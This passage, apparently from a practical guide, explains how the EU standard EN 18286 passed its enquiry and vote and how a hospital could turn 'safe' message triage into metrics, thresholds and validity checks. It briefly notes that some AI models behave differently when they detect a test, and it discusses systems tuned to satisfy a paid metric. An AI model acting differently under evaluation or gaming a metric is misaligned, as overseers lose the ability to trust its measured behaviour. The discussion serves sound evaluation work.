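A European draft goes through more formal stages. A working group of JTC 21 writes it. CEN and CENELEC then open a public enquiry, in which their members, the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, consult people in their own countries, vote on the draft and send in comments. The committee then works through the comments. It may revise the text and put a final draft to a second ballot, the *formal vote*. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the European Commission can cite it in the Official Journal.

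Only CEN's national members vote, not companies, unions or hospitals. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance calls this the national delegation principle and says each member should collect and balance the views of interested parties in its country. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, according to its *Voting policy*. One of the counts appears to cover only members from countries where EU law applies.

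The enquiry is the last good opportunity to change the technical content. Under the guidance, technical comments on the final draft are held for the next revision or amendment. After the vote, CEN's central office has five weeks to prepare the final text, and the committee's secretary has two weeks to proofread it. The office corrects only editorial errors that both its editor and the secretary consider obvious beyond doubt. It records every other comment as "noted for future consideration".

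A draft standard can be hard to find, and access to it depends on the country. When the standards expert Adam Leon Smith wrote about the enquiry on EN 18286, a reader asked where people outside the CEN process could see the text. ELOT, the Greek standards body, posted text from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website, while DIN (2026) offered a German and English edition from €149.80. According to CEN's 2025 report, 31 of its national members, or 91.2%, have an online platform for comments.

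National and European deadlines can also differ. DIN listed its national enquiry on EN 18286 as open until 20 April 2026, almost three months after the European enquiry closed. A commenter should ask the national body which date applies and whether a comment sent by then will still reach the committee.

### The passage of EN 18286

EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to complete this route. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, including how the provider monitors an AI system after release. "Quality" here means compliance with the Act, whereas in ordinary quality management it includes meeting customers' expectations. A provider could therefore fail the standard even if the hospital was very happy with its assistant.

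| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| October 2024 | The standards bodies approve the project |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes after 12 weeks |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce its publication |
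| 14 October 2026 | The standard becomes applicable after citation in the Official Journal |

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates up to January 2026, and the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives the dates of adoption and legal effect and identifies the Commission's act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

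Citation gave the standard its presumption of conformity, which Smith expected to cover Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The whole process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request, of which the enquiry took only 12 weeks. The committee could act on comments during the 20 weeks between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote.

The catalogue entries record the stages but not the number of comments or the committee's answers to them. An outsider can still see some of the changes by comparing texts.

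| Subject | Enquiry draft, October 2025 | Later text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | "Organizations that provide AI systems" | The same, but primarily those that provide high-risk systems |
| Activities in the scope | Definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement | Definition, implementation and maintenance |
| Meaning of "provider" | The Act's definition, with a note on distributors and others who may count as providers | A further note, in the final draft, that reads "provider" as the provider of a high-risk system |

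The last row relies on *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation by staff of BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification. Their analysis refers to clauses 8.8 and 9.7, which did not exist in the enquiry draft, and stops at clause 10.2, although the draft included clause 10.3, on improvement. So the committee had probably rearranged the text as well.

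The change in intended users matters to companies such as the maker of a low-risk shopping chatbot, which could reasonably have thought that the enquiry draft was written for it too. Article 17 places duties only on providers of high-risk systems, so a certificate of compliance would have meant little for the chatbot. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an assessor could apply about 47% of the clauses to such a provider as they stand and another 37% after reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% would lose their content. A buyer who sees EN 18286 on a product's label should therefore ask whether the product is high-risk under the Act.

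These changes are substantive, and comments from the enquiry may well have prompted them. The public record doesn't show who made those comments, or whether the committee would have made the changes anyway.

### The decision to skip a vote

In October 2025, two weeks before the enquiry on EN 18286 opened, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the working groups for final comments. After a positive enquiry, a draft could be published without a formal vote. The committee would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start immediately after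 publication.

The main argument for the decision is that delay leaves providers without a cited standard, so each has to interpret the Act for itself, and authorities may disagree with its interpretation. CEN-CENELEC points out that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. National bodies can still reject a draft at that stage.

The argument against skipping the formal vote on these terms is that a correct comment may have no effect on the text that gains legal force. If EN 18286 had skipped its vote this way, the changes to its scope would have had to wait for a second edition. Skipping the vote also puts national bodies in an awkward position, because CEN's guidance tells a member with technical comments to vote yes only if it could accept the draft without those changes. A member that objects to a small part of a draft must therefore either accept that part or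 vote against the whole draft.

EN 18286 appears to have had its formal vote anyway, since the catalogue records one and BSI's presentation refers to a final draft. EU lawmakers have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay makes it harder to justify rushing to publish a standard with known faults.

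From the first quarter of 2027, a draft approved at enquiry will by default go straight to publication, under a general reform described in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. The committee must first consider all the comments. If it agrees on technical changes, the draft needs a formal vote, which now lasts four weeks. The committee has six weeks after the enquiry to choose the next step, and if it doesn't respond, publication goes ahead.

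The new procedure is better for commenters than the October measure, because the committee can accept a good technical comment without waiting for a new edition. But accepting one means more work and another ballot, which gives a busy committee a reason to put off fixing a real fault until the next revision. Parts 4 and 5 of prEN 18229, on accuracy and robustness, will probably go through the new procedure.

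### Who takes part

Large companies can pay staff to write comments and to attend committee meetings, which take far more time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in a 2025 study that about 55% of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies.

That figure is a count of people, and their influence is harder to measure. Companies know how their systems work, so a committee without them would write poor tests. National bodies cast the votes, but companies can still influence the standard through their experts in the working group, who help choose the wording that everyone else comments on. A national body may also rely on experts from the same companies when it decides how to vote.

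Outsiders have had trouble checking who the experts work for. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, concerned the diversity of experts in JTC 21. On 12 May 2025 the complainant asked the Commission for access to documents on the experts' affiliations. The complainant also sent the Commission a paper in which an external lawyer argued that the standards process must respect EU principles on transparency and participation. The experts' affiliations matter more here than for an ordinary industry standard, because a cited standard affects how authorities apply a law. A public list of affiliations would let people judge how balanced the group is.

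Seventeen organisations have partner or liaison status in JTC 21, according to Smith. They include groups that represent the public, such as ETUC for trade unions, ANEC for consumers and Equinet for equality bodies. They can comment on drafts but not vote.

In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that protect consumers. This is evidence that ANEC had access to the drafting process, but the statement does not identify a clause that ANEC changed.

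CEN and CENELEC deny that the process is closed. They say that JTC 21 has brought together the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small businesses, academics and non-governmental organisations. They also cite a task group on inclusiveness, which has run workshops and surveys and issued newsletters. This is compatible with Corporate Europe Observatory's figure, because a committee can include many kinds of organisation and still have a majority from business. Figures on whose comments the committee accepted would be better evidence of influence than what either side has offered, and a hospital could ask its national body for them.

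### Writing a comment that a committee can use

A usable comment identifies the clause, explains the problem, supplies replacement wording and gives evidence. A committee can't act on a general opinion such as "The standard should take patient safety more seriously", even if it is fair. Suppose clause 7.2 of a draft standard reads: "The provider shall measure the accuracy of the AI system and report the result to the deployer." The hospital could send the following comment.

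| Element | Comment |
|---|---|
| Clause | 7.2, first sentence |
| Type | Technical |
| Problem | Overall accuracy gives the same weight to a missed urgent case as to a false alarm. When urgent cases are rare, a system can score highly and miss all of them. |
| Replacement wording | "Where an AI system sorts cases by urgency, the provider shall report the share of urgent cases that the system missed and the share of routine cases that it marked as urgent. Before testing, the provider shall state and justify the highest acceptable value for each. The provider shall also report how many urgent cases the test included and who decided which cases were urgent." |
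| Evidence | Our hospital receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 are urgent. A program that marked every message as routine would have an accuracy of 98% and miss all 200. Our assistant has an accuracy of 92% and misses 10. |

The wording refers to "cases" because a general committee also writes for banks and emergency call centres and would probably reject a clause about hospital messages. It contains no pass mark for the same reason, and it covers false alarms as well as missed cases.

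The proposed clause's verb also matters, because in standards "shall" expresses a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A provider could ignore the clause if it used "should". In its definition of an AI system, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 even replaced the Act's "may" with "can" to follow the conventions for verbs in standards.

The evidence is short enough for a committee member to check during a meeting. Real figures from the hospital's records would be stronger than an example, but the hospital would need to remove anything that could identify a patient, because NIST makes submissions public, including attachments. NIST accepted marked-up documents, lists and letters on its TEVV outline, so a small organisation need not worry much about format.

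For a European draft, the hospital should send the comment to its national standards body well before the deadline and explain whether the fault justifies a vote against the draft, because the national body must decide this during the enquiry. Better still, it could ask to join the national committee that follows JTC 21 and propose wording for Part 4 of prEN 18229 while the experts are still writing it.

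## Turning a property such as safety into a metric

"Safe" is too vague a word for a contract or a comment to a committee. The hospital first has to turn it into a rule that two people would apply in the same way. The work has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the number will serve.
2. State the construct.
3. Break the construct into parts that people can observe.
4. Choose the instrument that does the observing, such as a panel of nurses, a test program or an automated judge.
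5. Write the scoring rule, which turns the observations into a number.
6. Set the threshold from the cost of each kind of error.

The order of the steps matters because a team that starts at step 4, with a benchmark it already has, will get a number and then have to look for a decision it could inform.

### From a decision to something people can count

The hospital has to decide whether version 2 of the assistant may sort messages without a nurse reading the routine pile the same day. The most important number for that decision is how many urgent messages end up in the routine pile. If the hospital only wanted to plan nurses' shifts, it could count the messages in the urgent pile and ignore the missed ones.

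Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating generative AI to measuring ideology or democracy, constructs that social scientists cannot observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. They adapt a social science framework with four levels. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, including what to observe and how to combine the observations. The *measurement instruments* are the tools and procedures for collecting and scoring observations, such as rating guidelines and classifiers. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

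Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". An evaluator might narrow it to three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then search the research literature for typical patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times a pattern occurs in an output is an *indicator*, a variable that someone can count, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text in that output. The evaluator chooses who will count only after these steps. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups have experience of such text, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training.

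Writing the definition down before building the metric lets people who can't read code argue about it. Someone from an affected group might object that the definition omits calling disabled people "inspirational". They would struggle to notice the omission if the definition existed only in a scoring program.

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often don't define the property they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts. The hospital would have the same problem if one nurse treated "my tablets run out tomorrow" as urgent and another did not.

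The paper argues from examples and does not test whether evaluations built this way are better. It also concedes that adopting the framework takes a lot of work. A shop that sorts refund requests may need only a one-line definition. The hospital has more reason to make the effort, because every figure in its table depends on which 200 messages count as urgent.

"Safe sorting" could mean that urgent messages arrive in time, that false alarms don't overwhelm the nurses, or that no group of patients fares worse than another. The hospital decides to cover all three and starts by defining urgency. A message is urgent if, judging from its text and the patient's record when it arrived, the patient needs a clinician's reply within four hours. This definition excludes hindsight, so if a patient mentions a mild headache and has a stroke two days later, the message doesn't automatically count as a miss.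 Clinicians who object to this can say so before anyone has rated a message.

The definition gives two indicators: how often the assistant sorts urgent messages as routine, and how often it sorts routine messages as urgent. To measure these, two nurses read each message without seeing the assistant's decision, and a doctor settles disagreements. The nurses have to read messages from both groups, because checking only those sorted as urgent would never reveal an urgent message that the assistant missed.

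### The stages of NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST's draft AI 200-2 sets out a similar sequence for organisations that design their own assessments. NIST announced the draft in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and accepted comments until 6 October. The framework's four stages roughly match the six steps. Marks (2026) lists the stages by name in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*.

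| Step | Level in Wallach and colleagues | Stage in the TEVV-Athlon |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision | None; part of the context | Articulate and organize |
| State the construct | From background to systematized concept | Define and construct |
| Break it into observable parts | Systematized concept | Define and construct |
| Choose the instrument | Measurement instruments | Define and construct |
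| Write the scoring rule | Systematized concept and instruments | Define and construct |
| Set the threshold | None | No stage of its own |
| Run the test | Measurements | Apply and measure |
| Interpret the result | Interrogation, which tests validity | Synthesize and interrogate |

The framework produces a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of Events and Tools that yield data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts of interest. In the hospital's case, one Event could be sorting a month of old messages, and another could be a trial day with nurses at work. The nurses' rating guide could be a Tool, and missed urgent messages could be a Block.

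According to Marks, the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. If the hospital paid its provider based on sensitivity alone, the provider could raise it by having the assistant mark more messages as urgent. To counter this, NIST proposes combining several kinds of evaluation and including real-world testing.

### Common metrics and what they hide

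Most of the formulas below use four counts. True positives (TP) are the 190 urgent messages a day that the assistant sorts as urgent. False negatives (FN) are the 10 urgent messages it misses, false positives (FP) are its 784 false alarms, and true negatives (TN) are the 9,016 routine messages it leaves alone.

| Metric | Formula | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 95% |
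| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 92% |
| Positive predictive value, another name for precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 19.5% |
| Negative predictive value | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 99.9% |
| Expected calibration error | Sum over score bands of (share of messages in the band) × (gap between average score and true share urgent) | 1 percentage point |
| Robustness loss | Sensitivity on original messages − sensitivity on disturbed messages | 7 percentage points |
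| Success on all k tries | Urgent messages caught on every one of k tries ÷ urgent messages | 77% to 95% for k = 5 |

Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, and it gives every miss the same weight. If 20 of the 200 urgent messages describe emergencies such as chest pain, the assistant could miss ten of those 20 and still score 95%.

**Specificity** can hide a heavy workload when routine cases are common, as the assistant's 784 false alarms a day show.

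**Predictive values** depend on the *base rate*, the share of messages that are truly urgent. If a flu outbreak raised it from 2% to 4%, the positive predictive value would rise from 19.5% to 33% with no improvement in the assistant. The negative predictive value looks reassuring because urgent messages are rare. At a 2% base rate, even the program that marks every message as routine would reach 98%.

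**Calibration error** applies to systems that give a probability. Suppose the assistant gives each message a score for how likely it is to be urgent. The scores are calibrated if 20% of the messages with a score of 20% turn out to be urgent. To calculate the error, an evaluator divides the messages into score bands and compares the average score in each band with the true share of urgent messages. Say the average score is 30% in the urgent pile, where the true share is 19.5%, and 0.1% in the routine pile, where the true share is 0.11%. Treating each pile as one band gives

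0.0974 × 10.5 points + 0.9026 × 0.01 points ≈ 1 point.

The average error is low despite a gap of more than ten points in the pile that nurses read, because that pile holds fewer than a tenth of the messages. A low error also doesn't make the scores useful. An assistant that gave every message a score of 2% would have a calibration error of zero but could not sort the messages.

**Robustness loss** covers only the disturbance the evaluator tried, in this case the typing errors that made the assistant miss 14 more urgent messages. A system that caught half of the urgent messages both before and after the change would have no loss. The difference can also hide individual changes, because an assistant that missed 20 more messages but caught six it had previously missed would show the same net loss of 14. The evaluator has to compare decisions one by one to find those changes. Artificial Analysis,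 a company that tests AI models, makes a similar comparison in its AA-Symmetry test, which checks that a decision stays consistent when its options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated.

**Success on all k tries** measures consistency. If the assistant had an independent 95% chance of catching each urgent message on each try, its chance of catching a given message on all five tries would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If it always missed the same 5% of messages and always caught the rest, the figure would stay at 95%. The metric separates these cases, but it scores a message caught four times out of five the same as one never caught. The choice of k also needs to be justified. Five tries make sense for an agent that repeats a task every day, but most patients send a message once.

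### How a definition moves a result

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which readers can easily mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models work without search tools, and their instructions tell them that declining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three metrics use these counts:

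- Accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
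| How often does the model give a wrong answer? | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| When it answers, how often is it wrong? | 12 ÷ 92 | 13% |
| When it doesn't give the right answer, how often does it guess wrongly? | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |

If the model then learned the answers to the eight questions it had declined, it would have 88 right and 12 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 100%, although its number of wrong answers would stay the same.

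The invented model closely resembles the current leader in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2, which has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The other figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and "about" marks values calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
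|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | About 57% | 67 | About 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | About 65% | 50% | 48 | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 54 | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | 46 | About 2% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. OpenAI's newest models have similar rates, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

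Professional writers misread the hallucination rate too. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, the two figures could not add up to more than 100%. The rate is actually a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its published net score of 13.

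A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have had a net score of 0 in the 2025 tests, enough for fourth place among 36 models. On the current list, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

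The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so it depends on a judgment about how much wrong answers matter. A hospital that wanted facts about drug doses might subtract four points for each wrong answer. On the published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon would then score about 40 and Fable 5.2 about 31, which reverses their order. This calculation assumes that the models would answer the same questions under the harsher rule, but they might decline more often if their instructions described it.

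A benchmark score depends on the questions as well as the formula. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. A score from version 1 therefore cannot serve as a baseline for version 1.1.

### When fairness metrics conflict

The hospital also wants the assistant to treat groups of patients equally, but it has to specify what should be equal. Suppose 4% of messages from patients over 75 are urgent, compared with 1% of those from patients under 40. The assistant has the same sensitivity (95%) and specificity (92%) for both groups. The results for 10,000 messages from each group are as follows.

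| | Over 75 | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 400 | 100 |
| Urgent and caught | 380 | 95 |
| False alarms | 768 | 792 |
| Positive predictive value | 380 ÷ 1,148 = 33% | 95 ÷ 887 = 11% |

The assistant meets one standard of fairness, because an urgent message is equally likely to reach a nurse quickly whoever sends it, but it fails another. Among messages marked "urgent", one in three from older patients is actually urgent, compared with one in nine from younger patients. Nurses who notice this may start to open younger patients' messages last.

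To raise the younger group's predictive value to 33% at the same sensitivity, the provider would have to cut that group's false alarms from 792 to 192, which means a specificity of about 98%. This would take a better assistant, because requiring stronger signs of urgency from younger patients would make the current one miss more of their urgent messages.

The conflict is general. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a proof for systems that give scores, based on three conditions:

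- Calibration within each group: of the messages with a given score, that share is truly urgent.
- Balance for urgent messages: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for routine messages: their average score is the same in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of a routine message and *y* the average score of an urgent one. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of urgent messages. The hospital's groups therefore give two equations:

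- Over 75: 9,600*x* + 400*y* = 400, so *y* = 1 − 24*x*
- Under 40: 9,900*x* + 100*y* = 100, so *y* = 1 − 99*x*

Both equations hold only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means every routine message scores zero and every urgent one scores 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and imperfect scores could satisfy them.

The conditions are slightly different for yes-or-no decisions like the ones in the table. When base rates are unequal, equal sensitivity and specificity give equal positive predictive values only if the assistant raises no false alarms or detects no true cases.

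More representative training data may improve the assistant, but it cannot remove the conflict while the base rates differ and errors remain, so the hospital has to choose. It decided in step 1 that the main danger is an urgent message that nobody reads, so it requires a minimum sensitivity in every group and reports predictive values without setting a threshold for them. It should also check the base rates, because if the raters overlook urgency in messages written in a second language, that group's base rate will look lower than it is.

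### Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

The hospital still has to justify its 95%. Suppose the provider can run the assistant at three settings that differ in how readily it marks a message as urgent. After talking with clinicians and patients, the hospital decides that one missed urgent message is as bad as 100 false alarms.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost, counted in false alarms |
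|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 20 | 490 | 20 × 100 + 490 = 2,490 |
| 95% | 92% | 10 | 784 | 10 × 100 + 784 = 1,784 |
| 98% | 80% | 4 | 1,960 | 4 × 100 + 1,960 = 2,360 |

Moving from the 90% setting to the 95% setting gives the nurses 304 more messages to read, of which ten are urgent, or about one in 30. Moving from 95% to 98% adds 1,182 more, of which six are urgent, or about one in 197. A hospital willing to accept 100 false alarms to prevent one miss should therefore choose the 95% setting.

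Any choice of setting implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even though some people will object to quantifying a patient's safety. Stating the ratio lets others challenge it. The ratio doesn't need to be exact, because the 95% setting remains the best choice as long as a miss is between 30 and 195 times as bad as a false alarm. The shop that sorts refund requests might use a ratio of two, and would then do best with the 90% setting.

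If a system gives probabilities, the same weights for misses and false alarms determine the cut-off for marking a message as urgent. If *M* is the weight of a miss and *F* the weight of a false alarm, marking a message as urgent is worthwhile when its probability of being urgent is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). When a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. This rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated near 1%, which a low average calibration error doesn't guarantee.

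Staff time also limits how many false alarms are workable. If a nurse needs three minutes for each one, 784 a day take about 39 hours and 1,960 would take 98. When the urgent pile is too long to read in time, even a message correctly placed in it can wait too long. Emergencies also need separate treatment, because giving all misses the same weight counts missed chest pain the same as a missed infected cut.

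### A metric specification for safe sorting

A written specification lets the provider, the hospital and an outside assessor calculate the same number. The hospital's could read as follows.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether version 2 may sort live messages without a nurse reading the routine pile the same day |
| Construct | Safe sorting: urgent messages reach the urgent pile, whoever sends them, and false alarms do not swamp the nurses |
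| Definition of "urgent" | Judging from the message and the patient's record when it arrived, the patient needs a clinician's reply within four hours |
| Sample | A random sample of all patient messages, from both piles and in every language, with no messages from the training data; the hospital fixes its size before testing |
| Instrument | Two nurses rate each message without seeing the assistant's decision, using a guide with examples and counterexamples; a doctor settles disagreements |
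| Scoring rule | The assistant's first decision counts. If it makes no decision on an urgent message, this counts as a miss unless the message goes straight to a nurse |
| Metrics | Sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN); specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP) |
| Thresholds | Sensitivity of at least 95% overall and in each age and language group; specificity of at least 92% overall |
| Justification | One miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and nurses can handle about 800 false alarms a day |
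| Report without a threshold | Every missed emergency, described individually; positive predictive value by group; sensitivity lost when testers add typing errors; share of urgent messages caught on all five tries |
| Not covered | Quality of the drafted replies, privacy, and how soon nurses open the urgent pile |

The scoring rule specifies how to treat cases in which the system gives no answer, which is what causes confusion in the hallucination rate. The last row follows Marks's advice that anyone who relies on an evaluation should ask what it didn't test.

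With the figures from the earlier bias example, the assistant would meet the overall threshold for sensitivity but fail the specification, because it caught only 87.5% of the urgent messages from patients who are not fluent in the hospital's main language. Five misses in one day are weak evidence, but a nurse should keep reading the messages from this group that the assistant marks as routine until the hospital has tested more messages.

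## Checking that a metric measures what it claims

Two assessors who follow the hospital's specification should get the same sensitivity for the assistant, but both could be wrong about patient safety. For example, if the nurses' rating guide omits mental health, everyone who uses it may rate a message about suicidal thoughts as routine. The hospital therefore needs evidence that its metric is valid.

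*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) provides the usual list of what to check, combining traditions from political science, education and psychology and applying them to computer systems. It treats validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for, and lists seven aspects of it. Two are fairly loose, namely whether the results look plausible and whether they support known hypotheses about the construct. Each of the other five suggests a test that a metric can fail.

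One example is software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest care needs, but it predicted patients' future care costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

### Coverage of the construct

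A metric has *content validity* if it covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. Care costs lack content validity as a measure of health needs because they leave out untreated needs and include differences in access to care.

To test coverage, the hospital can ask clinicians who haven't seen the test set to list the kinds of urgent message they receive, then count how many of each kind the set contains. Suppose 20 of the 200 urgent messages a day concern mental health and the test set has none. If the assistant catches 176 of the other 180 but only 10 of these 20, the test will show a sensitivity of 98%. The true figure is 93%, below the hospital's threshold.

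### Agreement with an independent measure

*Convergent validity* means that a metric agrees with other measures of the same construct. The hospital could ask a second group of clinicians, who have never seen the rating guide, how soon they would want to answer each message. If they would answer many "routine" messages within the hour, the guide is probably at fault. The second measure has to be independent, because two metrics can agree by sharing a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of reoffending risk scores, which may agree because they all count arrests instead of crimes.

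AI safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing often rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly produced similar rankings. Benchmarks of bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. This doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several separate things. But a buyer can't assume that a model that scores well on one bias benchmark will do well on another.

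### Separation from unrelated abilities

A metric has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't also measure other constructs. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model has only become better at reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

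The scoring method can also matter. In the same data, a shared answer format, such as multiple choice or free text scored by an automated judge, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

The hospital can test whether its safety metric also measures something else by changing a detail that should not affect the score. If it adds a polite but empty sentence to a sample of drafted replies and their safety scores rise, the metric is partly measuring length. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that automated judges favoured long answers, and that this bias was smaller in stronger judges but did not disappear.

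### Prediction of results in real use

Measurements have *predictive validity* if they predict related outcomes that were not used to calculate them. Care costs also failed this test, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

This evidence takes a lot of work to collect, since someone has to observe the outcomes. The hospital could try both versions of the assistant in a few clinics and have nurses read a random sample of the messages each version marked as routine. If version 2 scored three points higher in the laboratory but misses just as many urgent messages in the clinics as version 1, the laboratory test is a poor guide for choosing between them.

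According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), developers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes that people assume they represent, and systems with strong scores often prove less useful in practice. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds a stricter requirement, *incremental validity*, which means that a benchmark should improve predictions of those outcomes beyond what a general measure of capability provides. A test of medical reasoning that ranks models exactly as a general test does gives a hospital no new information.

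### Effects of using the metric

The last kind of evidence, *consequential validity*, concerns what happens once people act on the numbers. Many US school districts scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results and used the scores in decisions about jobs and resources. Jacobs and Wallach recount that some teachers responded by teaching to the test, and that schools manipulated their scores. One teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which also casts doubt on the metric's repeatability.

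The hospital would face the problem described by Goodhart's law if it paid its provider by the share of replies that a judge rated safe. The provider could make the assistant end every reply with advice to call an ambulance if symptoms get worse. The score would rise, but patients with a mild rash would be needlessly alarmed and might learn to ignore the advice.

A provider paid on one metric can also be checked with a second measure that it can't see and isn't paid for. If the paid metric improves for six months while the hidden one stays flat, the provider has probably learned to satisfy the metric without making patients safer. This can happen without cheating, because developers who keep working to improve on one benchmark select methods that suit it. The usual remedy is to keep some test items secret and replace them from time to time, although outsiders then can't check the secret items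 for mistakes.

Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so evaluators should make test cases look like ordinary use and compare the test results with the models' behaviour after release.

### How often benchmark builders check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their builders had justified them. They filtered 46,114 articles from six leading conferences by keyword, then with a language model and finally by human reading. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including how its builders defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

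About 22% of the benchmarks in the review did not define what they measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of validity. The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse.

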